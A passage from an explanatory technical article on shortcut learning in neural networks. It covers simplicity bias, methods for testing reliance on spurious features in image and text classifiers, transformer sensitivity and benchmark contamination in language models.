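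3. **Suppression.** The network now classifies most examples correctly and with growing confidence, so they produce little pressure to change the weights. If γ is the average margin by which the output favours the class that x₃ indicates, the growth of the XOR part slows by a factor of about e^(−γ).

After about log(d)/η steps, the network's accuracy is near 100% on examples where x₃ agrees with the label and near 0% where x₃ disagrees, and it approaches these limits as d grows. Without the spurious feature, a similar amount of data would be enough to learn XOR. The network never sees the same batch twice, so overfitting can't explain the failure, and its accuracy on new data from the same source approaches 100%.

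The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and a nearly perfect spurious correlation, with λ much smaller than 1/log(d). Only the suppression stage needs this last assumption. If the share of exceptions stays fixed as d grows, the weight on x₃ eventually stops increasing, at a margin of about ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the network may still learn XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case in a simplified model of one unit, where the XOR part grows at the rate

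R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature takes longer to catch up when exceptions are rarer. In simulations with enough exceptions, some units learned XOR and the network classified both groups correctly, though other units still responded to x₃. There is still no full proof for a fixed share of exceptions, and the theorem doesn't cover deep networks or photographs.

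### Changing which feature the network learns

If a network's design contributes to simplicity bias, changing the design should change which feature the network uses. Teney and colleagues tested this in 2025 by searching for new activation functions. Their program repeatedly trained a network with a candidate function, measured its accuracy on held-out data, and adjusted the function to improve that accuracy.

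They applied the method to pictures that each joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, using all ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. They then produced two activation functions, one using held-out pictures in which only the digit was informative and the other using held-out pictures in which only the photograph was. Each function made the network rely more on the intended half, although the training pictures were the same.

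The shift was incomplete, and accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data in which only the photographs predicted the label. With enough training, the networks again relied mainly on the simpler features. The method also needs held-out data in which the digit and the photograph indicate different labels, so a developer must already know about the shortcut.

The same study shows that simplicity bias can be unhelpful even without a planted shortcut. On the 16 tabular datasets, activation functions designed for each dataset helped most where the most accurate networks had high total variation. On the Electricity dataset, the ReLU network computed the smoothest function and was the least accurate of the networks compared. The best network applied a separate learned function to each column, which gave it sharp boundaries like those of a decision tree.

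For ordinary image classification, however, the search found little improvement over ReLU. When Teney and colleagues had networks output the class of the same images as a single number, more complex functions did better. So the best level of complexity can depend on the form of the output as well as on the images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, some networks had the same complexity but different accuracies, so accuracy also depends on other properties.

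### Prominent features

A network may also rely on a spurious feature because the feature is prominent, even if it is no simpler than the core feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Hermann and colleagues generated examples from two features and placed each along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying one feature by a constant made it more available to the network without changing how well it predicted the label. When both features gave the right label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even though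 it was right only 85% of the time. The researchers used that classifier as the baseline because some use of the shortcut was statistically justified.

Deeper networks had a larger bias towards availability, and networks without nonlinear units had little. Using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues also derived that a linear network has no such bias, while a ReLU network always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

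In this experiment, a linear function can follow either feature, so effective degree can't distinguish the two. The Jacobian norm can, but by that measure the shortcut is simpler. The shortcut feature has been multiplied by 64, so a function that recovers it must divide by 64, which makes its Jacobian norm 64 times smaller than that of a function that follows the core feature at its original scale.

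Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features. An image network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background made networks more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings.

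*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model trained by gradient descent. Suppose the core feature always predicts the label and has strength β_c, while the spurious feature has strength β_s and is right in a share p of the examples. The spurious feature dominates learning if

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c.

The two sides are proportional to how far the first training step moves the two weights. If the spurious feature is right 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature for its weight to move further. The paper calls this simplicity bias, although both features are equally simple functions of the input.

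The training algorithm can also affect whether a network relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to MNIST digits and compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features more evenly. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

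### Complex spurious features

The core feature can also be the simpler one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) describes learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys the training labels. The message contains a description of a rule and corrections for its mistakes. A complex rule takes longer to describe but may need less correction.

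For example, suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and gets 5% of labels wrong, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and makes no mistakes. Correcting the simple rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter message beyond about 3,500 examples. More data helps if the simple rule is the shortcut, but it makes the network learn the shortcut if the complex rule relies on details of the hospital that happen to match the labels. Kasetty and colleagues predict both outcomes, and in their tests on partly artificial data, networks switched between features in the same order as the best compressor.

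By the same argument, more joined pictures would not help. The digit already predicts every label correctly, so adding a description of a car would make the function longer without correcting any mistakes.

### Simple and overfitted at the same time

Relying on simple features doesn't guarantee a small generalisation gap either. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue. They compared ordinary images of stained tissue with infrared images of the same sections. The infrared images record chemical information in ten channels.

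| Images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% | 6.2 points |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% | 11.2 points |

The infrared networks mostly used the overall spectrum, the equivalent of colour, and largely ignored the shapes in the tissue. When Oh and colleagues retrained them on images reduced to a single average spectrum, test accuracy changed by less than half a point. The same treatment lowered the stained-tissue networks' accuracy by more than 20 points. By one estimate, the infrared networks' last layer also used about 20 dimensions, compared with 31 for the stained-tissue networks.

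Yet access to the full images raised the infrared networks' training accuracy by about five points, with no benefit on the test set. In Oh and colleagues' explanation, the spectrum alone fits most training examples, so training does little to make the networks learn the structure of the tissue. The networks fit the remaining examples with small additions to the spectral rule that don't carry over to new patients. The spectrum is partly a core feature, because it reflects the chemistry of the tumour.

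The confidence intervals of the two gaps overlap, and the study didn't measure effective degree or region counts. It still shows why a developer can't sort networks into simple ones that rely on shortcuts and complex ones that have overfitted. A network can both rely too much on a simple feature and memorise accidental details of the training data.

### What follows from a complexity score

Among networks trained in the same way on the same task, a higher score is a reason to suspect a larger generalisation gap, but not proof of one, because the correct rule may be complex, as on some of the tabular datasets. A lower score is little help in predicting how the network will perform once a spurious correlation disappears.

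A low score can sometimes show that a network hasn't learned the core rule. For instance, a function that is a straight line on every path can't compute XOR. For the joined pictures, a developer could train a second network on the vehicles alone and measure both networks on the same paths. A much lower score for the first network would suggest that it ignores the vehicles. No published experiment has validated this comparison, and it requires isolating the core feature, which is rarely possible. If the first network scored as high as the second, that would not show that it uses the vehicles, because a network that combines a shortcut with memorised noise could also score that high.

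Refining the complexity score can't remove this limitation. The network trained on joined pictures has learned the right rule if users want it to read digits, but a shortcut if they want it to recognise vehicles. The function, the inputs and every complexity score are the same in both cases, so detecting the shortcut requires knowing which feature is supposed to matter.

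## Testing which input features the function depends on

If a developer suspects that a network relies on a particular feature, such as which scanner took an X-ray, they can measure that reliance directly. They need either a way to change the feature or enough examples in which its usual correlation with the label doesn't hold. Features that nobody suspects are harder to test, because the developer must first find them.

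### Changing one feature at a time

An *intervention test* has three steps:

1. Record the network's output for an input.
2. Change the feature, keep everything else the same, and record the output again.
3. Repeat for many inputs and summarise how much the output changed.

One such test is to switch the scanner from +1 to −1 for the same patient, as in the earlier example. With sigmoid(10x), the predicted probability of a fracture falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and with sigmoid(2x) it falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Both networks change every prediction, so a developer who counts changed predictions will find them equally reliant on the scanner.

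The summary should use the absolute value of each change. Under the rule −x₁x₂ from the previous section, flipping x₁ raises the output by 2 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 for the other half. The average signed change is therefore zero, even though the output depends on x₁ for every input.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the test into a score. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. To compute the *spurious score*, they took untagged images that the network placed in other age groups, added the tag, and measured the share that the network then moved to the pre-puberty group. They treated a score above 0.85 as proof that a network relied on the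 added signal, and called a network normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested.

A careful test includes both adding a feature and removing it, because the two can give different results. Suppose a network predicts "horse" whenever it finds either a tag or the shape of a horse. Adding the tag to a photograph of a car changes the prediction to "horse", but removing the tag from a photograph of a horse changes nothing, because the shape is still there.

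*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) calculates a worst-case error by setting the spurious feature in each example to the value that causes the largest loss, then averaging these losses. If a model uses only core features, its worst-case error equals its ordinary error. If a network's predictions depend only on the scanner, and scanner and label always agree in the test set, its ordinary error is 0% but its worst-case error is 100%, because for every image some scanner value makes the prediction wrong.

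Some features are easy to change. A program can overwrite a column in a table, add an irrelevant detail to a maths question, or randomise the digits in the joined pictures. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. It is much harder to make an X-ray look as if it came from another scanner, because the scanner affects the whole image. In such cases, developers have to use the examples they already have.

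### Comparing accuracy across groups

The alternative is to sort the test examples into groups by label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, which makes four groups. UrbanCars, a set of car pictures, has eight, because the background and an accompanying object can each agree or disagree with either of the two types of car. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, as the most common measure. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also reports accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, to check whether a correction that raises accuracy on conflicting examples lowers it on these.

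*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance, but the drop also depends on how difficult each group is. Suppose an emergency department and an outpatient clinic use different scanners, and most fractures are obvious breaks in the emergency department but hairline cracks at the clinic. A network that uses only the bones might detect 95% of the fractures in the emergency images and 70% of those in the clinic's images. This 25-point gap doesn't come from relying on the scanner, but a network that does rely on it could have the same two scores. Difficulty can also hide reliance if the examples in which the feature and label conflict are the easy ones.

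An intervention test avoids this problem because it compares each image with an altered copy of itself. Without such a test, a developer can train a second network on data in which the feature and label are unrelated, as Bender and colleagues did with their two photoacoustic devices. If a gap remains in that network, it is more likely to come from difficulty than from reliance on the feature.

It also helps to check which group the network does worst on. *Out of Spuriousity* distinguishes this group from the minority group, which has the fewest training examples and in which the spurious feature usually points to the wrong label. The two are usually the same group, but not always. If the network does worst on a group where the spurious feature points to the correct label, reliance on that feature is unlikely to explain the poor performance.

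Conflicting examples are often scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several methods for removing shortcuts, using validation sets with only two examples in each minority group. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the study attributes some of its erratic results to the groups' small size.

Group accuracy and intervention tests can also give conflicting results for the same networks. In one experiment in *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023), one training method improved average accuracy across groups, but the network's predicted probabilities still changed a lot with the spurious feature. Another method did no better than ordinary training on group accuracy, but its network relied least on the spurious feature. The intervention test is the better guide to what the function depends on, provided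 the edits are good. Group accuracy is more useful for estimating how many errors people in each group will experience.

### How much error the reliance causes

Relying on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the feature keeps predicting the label. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, derive how much error this reliance adds once the feature stops predicting the label. Suppose a function h(c, s) predicts a number y from a core feature c and a spurious feature s. To remove the influence of s, let h̄(c) be the average of h(c, s) over the values s takes in deployment, with c held fixed.

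The prediction error splits into two parts, h − y = (h − h̄) + (h̄ − y). Squaring it and taking the average gives

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²] + 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)].

The last term disappears under one condition: in use, s must be independent of y once c is known. For any fixed c, h − h̄ then varies only with s, and h̄ − y varies only with y. Since s and y are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the average of h − h̄ is zero by definition. This leaves

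E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The first term is the error of the averaged predictor. The second is the variation that the spurious feature causes in the output, and it can only add to the error.

For example, let the correct answer be y = c and the learned function be h = 0.7c + 0.3s. If s equals c throughout the training data, then h = c and the training error is zero. Now suppose that when the network is used, s is independent of c, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging h over s gives 0.7c, which is off by 0.3c, so its mean squared error is 0.09. The variation from 0.3s adds another 0.09, so half of the total error of 0.18 comes from reliance on s.

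Averaging out s would therefore only halve the error. The remaining 0.09 also comes from the shortcut, because the function learned to use s and so gives c a weight of only 0.7. A network trained on c alone could have learned the correct weight of 1.

The second term can be small even if the function relies heavily on s. Suppose that s and c are normally distributed and remain correlated in use:

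| Correlation of s and c in use | Total error | Error of the averaged predictor | Variation caused by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

The function is the same in every row. In the last row, s always equals −c, so the shortcut does the most damage, but the variation term is zero because c determines s. An intervention test that changes s while holding c fixed gives the same result for reliance on s in all four rows, an output change of 0.3 per unit of s.

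The independence condition also matters, because if the correct answer in use were y = 0.7c + 0.3s, the function would make no errors, but the two terms would still add up to 0.18. The ink marks on the skin-lesion photographs are a realistic example, since removing the network's reliance on them could make it less accurate wherever doctors still draw them.

(Tanaka and colleagues also require a spurious feature to carry information about y during training that the core feature lacks. The example doesn't meet this requirement, since c alone determines y, but the decomposition uses only the condition about deployment.)

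### The Rubber Ruler Test

It's usually hard to be certain that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, but Tanaka and colleagues found a task where this is mathematically guaranteed. An optimisation algorithm searches for the input that gives a function its lowest value, and different algorithms do well on different functions. Researchers therefore train models to predict which algorithm will do best on a function, using numerical features computed from a sample of the function's values.

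Some of these algorithms only ever ask which of two values is lower. Their search is the same if someone stretches the scale unevenly, as when reading heights off a rubber ruler, because every higher point remains higher. But stretching changes many of the features that the model uses as inputs. The *Rubber Ruler Test* makes use of this:

1. Train the model on the original functions.
2. Stretch the values of each test function with a random, strictly increasing transformation.
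3. Run the algorithms again on the stretched functions to get the correct answers.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the original and stretched versions.

The main experiment used two such algorithms, CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead, with 2,400 training functions and 240 test functions. A neural network predicted how often one algorithm would beat the other. As expected, stretching left the correct answer exactly the same for all 240 test functions. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

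| Features given to the model | R², original functions | R², stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching can't change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All features, computed from ranks instead of values | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Value-based and rank-based features together | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The model with all 59 features got much of its large apparent advantage over the 36-feature model from information that the algorithms don't use. Adding the rank-based features hardly helped, so the model still used the other features even when good core features were available. Random forest and XGBoost, which are both based on decision trees, dropped from 0.83 to 0.17, so neural networks aren't the only models that learn this shortcut.

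The drop is strong evidence of reliance because the correct answers didn't change. For algorithms that use the values, stretching changes the answers too, so a drop could mean only that the model failed to predict the new answers. The comparison with the 36-feature model is less certain than it looks in the table, because the test functions come from only 24 families. When Tanaka and colleagues allowed for a different choice of families, the drop remained clear, but they could no longer tell which of the two models was better on stretched functions. Passing the test also doesn't make a model generally reliable. On families left out of training, every version did worse than always predicting the average.

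### Clustering explanation maps

All of these tests need someone to name a feature. *Explanation maps*, images that mark the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, can suggest candidates. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the prediction's score among the pixels.

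Researchers examined a neural network and an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both identified horses accurately, but maps of the pixels that influenced the Fisher vector classifier's output often highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

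Nobody can look through thousands of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups similar ones:

1. Compute an explanation map for every image of a class.
2. Sort the maps into clusters by similarity.
3. Look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

For horses, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also showed that the network used the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. They had padded the edges of each photograph because the network needed square inputs, and for aeroplanes this mostly produced borders of plain blue sky. The network's output changed considerably when they padded the images differently.

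In both cases, the maps only suggested a feature. The evidence that the classifier used it came from an intervention test.

### What explanations miss

In these examples, the shortcut was visible and confined to one part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations more broadly. They trained networks to rely on a known spurious signal, confirmed the reliance with their spurious score, and then checked whether explanations revealed the signal. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, and the signals were a small tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background.

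Four methods of drawing explanation maps all highlighted the tag when it was in the image, both in networks that relied on it and in networks that ignored it. The table shows each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
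| Knee arthritis | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the two ranges overlap almost completely. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the network relied on it when it didn't. But none of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

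Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people in practice by asking 200 participants to rate dog-breed networks from 1 (would definitely not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some knew that there might be spurious signals. The uninformed participants gave networks that relied on a spurious signal a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three types of explanation, which was lower but not low enough to reject them. Among the informed participants, only those using concept activation, which measures a network's response to features that the user has named, gave a median rating as low as 2.

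*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the signal is unknown, and reaches the milder conclusion that some explanations may be effective. The two results differ on how often explanations help, but under either one a suspected feature still needs to be checked by changing it, especially given the false alarms.

### Finding and verifying shortcuts in text

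Two systems from 2026 automate both the search for candidates and the check. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe one for text classifiers:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests patterns that appear often but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. **Filter.** The system keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
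3. **Screen.** It selects examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the network predicts the associated label more often there than in examples without the pattern.
4. **Verify.** A second language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a third language model checks the label. If the edit fails either check, the second model tries again.
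5. **Decide.** The system counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by a statistically significant amount and by more than a set threshold, which was 3 percentage points in the main experiment.

The third step compares groups of examples, so a difference in difficulty between them can look like reliance on the feature. The fourth step is an intervention test, which removes the feature from an input without changing the correct label. For example, "the lawyer has never met the doctor" contradicts "the doctor visited the lawyer". Changing the first sentence to "the lawyer and the doctor are strangers" removes "never" but keeps the contradiction. If the network then gives "contradiction" a much lower probability, it was probably relying on "never".

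Ravuru and Srivastava tested the system on BERT and a later model, RoBERTa, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. From 5,000 training examples, it selected ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap between the sentences, a shortcut that fails when subject and object are swapped. The system verified that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten, yet neither network relied on this pattern. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a feature, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

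UNMASK also examined online comments labelled toxic or harmless. A simple search for the ten words most strongly associated with a label found only insults. UNMASK, which had no access to the human annotations, found patterns covering six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked. A network that relies on words for these groups could classify a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a religion, for instance.

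UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a short piece of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on a text's topic or general style.

### Editing features in generated images

Removing words changes one feature of a text at a time, but images need a different method. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) proposes generating altered images that flip the network's prediction. The flip is correct if the alteration changes a feature that determines the label. Otherwise, it reveals a shortcut, which nobody had to specify in advance.

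Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, built a system called Detect on a similar idea. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 internal settings, or channels, many of which control a recognisable feature such as the lighting or the shape of the eyebrows. To test a network that detects glasses, Detect works as follows:

1. Generate a random face and record the network's logit for its prediction.
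2. Use derivatives to estimate how strongly each channel affects the logit, and keep the most influential ones in each layer of the generator.
3. Change each of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the logit, and generate a new face.
4. Keep the changes that lower the logit by more than 40%.
5. Show a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, the original face, the altered face and a map of the differences. It judges whether the glasses changed.

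A change that strongly affects the logit without altering the glasses counts as spurious. Chen and colleagues applied the system to two networks, starting from 88 random faces.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy for glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential channels judged relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Influential channels judged spurious | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share | 0.65 | 0.41 |

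The networks differ by about half a point in accuracy but respond to different features. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG ViT, a transformer with only its last layers trained on this task, responded more to face width and lighting.

Chen and colleagues also applied SpRAy to the glasses task. The maps formed a nearly continuous cloud instead of distinct clusters, and most highlighted the area around the eyes. A map shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether the network responds to the glasses or to the eyebrows just above them. Changing the glasses and eyebrows separately can show which one affects the network's output.

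The relevant share is still a rough measure of reliance, because it counts channels regardless of how often or how strongly they affect the output. Counting altered images instead gives 79% for ResNet50 and 33% for SWAG ViT, which ranks the networks in the same order but with a wider gap. The 40% threshold also includes changes that hardly matter to users. For example, a drop in the logit from 10 to 6 meets the threshold but only lowers the probability of glasses from 0.99995 to 0.998. All of the faces were artificial, so the results don't show how many real photographs either network would misclassify because of these features.

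### Edits that change too much or too little

An intervention test relies on changing only one feature. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property of a text fixed. In the lawyer example, the edit removes "never", but it also removes "met" and adds "strangers", and the network could be responding to either of those other changes.

Some edits change the correct answer. In a check of 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, the original label was still correct for 94. If each of the other six lowered a probability from almost 1 to almost 0, the average would fall by about 6 percentage points even if the network did not rely on the pattern. That is about twice the system's threshold, so only large effects are convincing.

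StyleGAN's channels don't separate features perfectly either. The relevant and spurious channels add up to 95 for SWAG ViT and 104 for ResNet50, but the comparison included only 60 and 94 distinct channels, respectively. Many channels were counted as both, apparently because they changed the glasses in some faces and something else in others. If one edit changes both the eyebrows and the rims of the glasses, a drop in the logit doesn't show which change caused it.

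An edit can also change the network's output through the traces it leaves, such as the grey box a developer uses to cover a tag. Placing the same box elsewhere in the image helps to separate the effect of the box from the effect of hiding the tag. Similarly, *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) found that networks trained on images with a certain type of edit often gave skewed results when tested with the same type, and it left those results out.

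Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence if several features carry the same information. Suppose a hospital's X-rays have both a tag and a characteristic brightness, and a network predicts a fracture if either is present. Changing only one of them leaves the prediction the same, so each test suggests that the network doesn't use that feature. Removing both would reverse the prediction. By default, UNMASK removes patterns together when they occur in the same text, which avoids this mistake but can attribute one pattern's effect to another. On the online comments, it confirmed all ten patterns for BERT when it removed them together, and nine when it removed them one at a time.

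### Core features that look spurious

Testing whether a network relies on a feature doesn't show whether it should. For example, UNMASK's search wrongly flagged ten words in each of two collections of film reviews as possible shortcuts because they strongly predicted whether a review was positive. These words express opinions, so the classifier should use them.

The verification step revealed the mistake. It could test five of the words in one collection and eight in the other, and removing them lowered the predicted probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The network may still have used such words, because the edits had to keep the review's opinion. They presumably replaced "terrible" with something like "awful", which kept the core feature in a different form. The same kind of substitution could hide a real shortcut. If an edit replaces "never" with "at no time", a network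 that relies on negation in general may not change its prediction.

Chen and colleagues define a feature as relevant if changing it alone can change the correct label. By this definition, the style of a pair of glasses is irrelevant to whether someone is wearing any, and Detect listed it among ResNet50's spurious features. But thin, rimless glasses are harder to see, so a network may reasonably be less certain about them without relying on a shortcut.

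A person or a model also has to judge which changes to an image would change its correct label. A vision-language model can do this for glasses, though its judgements matched people's less consistently on whether a feature was relevant than on whether a face had glasses. Chen and colleagues don't consider general-purpose models reliable enough for medical images. Their version of Detect without this judgement shows only that a change affected the diagnosis, so a radiologist would have to decide whether the changed feature reflects the bone or the scanner.

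## Tests for language models: memorised questions and irrelevant details

Derivatives and blended inputs can't be used directly on text, because words can't change by small amounts. Both can be computed on embeddings, but the scores then depend on how each model positions words in its embedding space. Researchers therefore usually test a language model's learned function by replacing a word, rewriting a question or adding a sentence, and recording whether the answer changes.

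### Sensitivity to single words

The *sensitivity* of a function is the number of parts of an input that can each change the output on their own. In the simplest case, the input x is a string of n symbols, each +1 or −1, and f returns +1 or −1. Its sensitivity at x is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i),

where x⊕i is x with symbol i flipped. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0. Parity, the product of all the symbols, has the maximum sensitivity of n, because any single flip reverses it. In the earlier example with three inputs, the shortcut x₃ has a sensitivity of 1 and the core rule −x₁x₂ has a sensitivity of 2, so the shortcut is again the simpler function.

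Most random replacements in a film review would produce nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore allow only plausible ones. They pick a set P of word positions, let a language model fill them with words that fit the rest of the sentence, and compute the variance of the output:

s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X)), where X agrees with x everywhere outside P.

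In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model replaces "gorgeous" with words such as "brilliant" and "charming", because the other adjectives are positive. A sentiment classifier scores every version +1, so the variance of the scores is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" range from "bleak", which the classifier scores −1, to "honest", which it scores +1, and the variance is 0.58.

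Changing a whole phrase can reverse a review's sentiment even if changing any one word in it can't. *Block sensitivity* is therefore the largest total possible when the sentence is divided into separate parts and their variances are added up.

Hahn and colleagues compared the sensitivity of 15 language tasks, using an accurate model in place of the correct function. Sensitivity was higher for the difficult tasks in a collection called GLUE than for simple text classification. High sensitivity in a trained model can therefore be appropriate. For example, when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing any of several words can reverse the correct answer.

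### Transformers favour low sensitivity

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, tend to have low sensitivity even before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared randomly initialised transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformers' functions were much more concentrated at very low sensitivity than the LSTMs'. With the starting weights developers use in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

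*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with at least one input where no single change affects the output. The theory implies that transformers should be practically unable to learn the function FIRST, which returns the first symbol, because every input to FIRST has exactly one symbol whose change affects the output. In the experiments, transformers did learn FIRST at practical input lengths, so the theorem is a poor guide to what training can achieve at those lengths.

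The preference can also lead a model to learn the wrong function, as *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) demonstrates with noisy inputs and a specially designed "trap" function. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is a limited measure, partly because it changes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and proposes disturbing all tokens at once.

As with images, a low score doesn't mean that a model has learned the right rule. Researchers have to design the change specifically to find memorised questions or a dependence on irrelevant details.

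### Leaked test questions

Developers compare language models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of the most popular, GSM8K, contains about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. If it does, the benchmark score is partly a training accuracy and can't reveal overfitting.

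*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes leaked test questions from *task contamination*, where the training data contain the benchmark's practice examples but not its test questions. A model that has seen 10,000 similar problems may solve a new one by routine.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the training data of models with up to 344 million weights. Adding just one copy of the questions lowered the loss on them below the estimated minimum for training without them. The effect may differ in the most capable models, which are far larger.

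The obvious check for memorised questions is to search the training data for them, but most developers don't publish their data. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that tests based on the probability a model assigns to a text perform close to chance in fair comparisons. Other tests give a model the start of a question and check whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) finds that these tests can produce false positives, because models can complete predictable text they have never seen, and false negatives, because a short period of further training can hide the fact that the questions were in the training data.

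*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a test called CoDeC, which measures a model's confidence in a text with and without other examples in the prompt. The examples usually raise confidence if the text is new, but lower it if the model has memorised the text, because they disrupt recall. The score is the share of benchmark items for which confidence falls.

To estimate how much a leak raised the benchmark score, researchers compare a model's accuracy on the public questions with its accuracy on rewritten or new ones. Correctly detecting a leak doesn't show how large its effect was.

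### Rewriting each question

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with variable names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. A rewritten question needs the same steps as the original but usually has a different answer, so a memorised answer is usually wrong. Most of the 25 models did worse on the rewritten questions. The researchers suggested that one explanation was leakage of test questions into the training data, and hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from that data.

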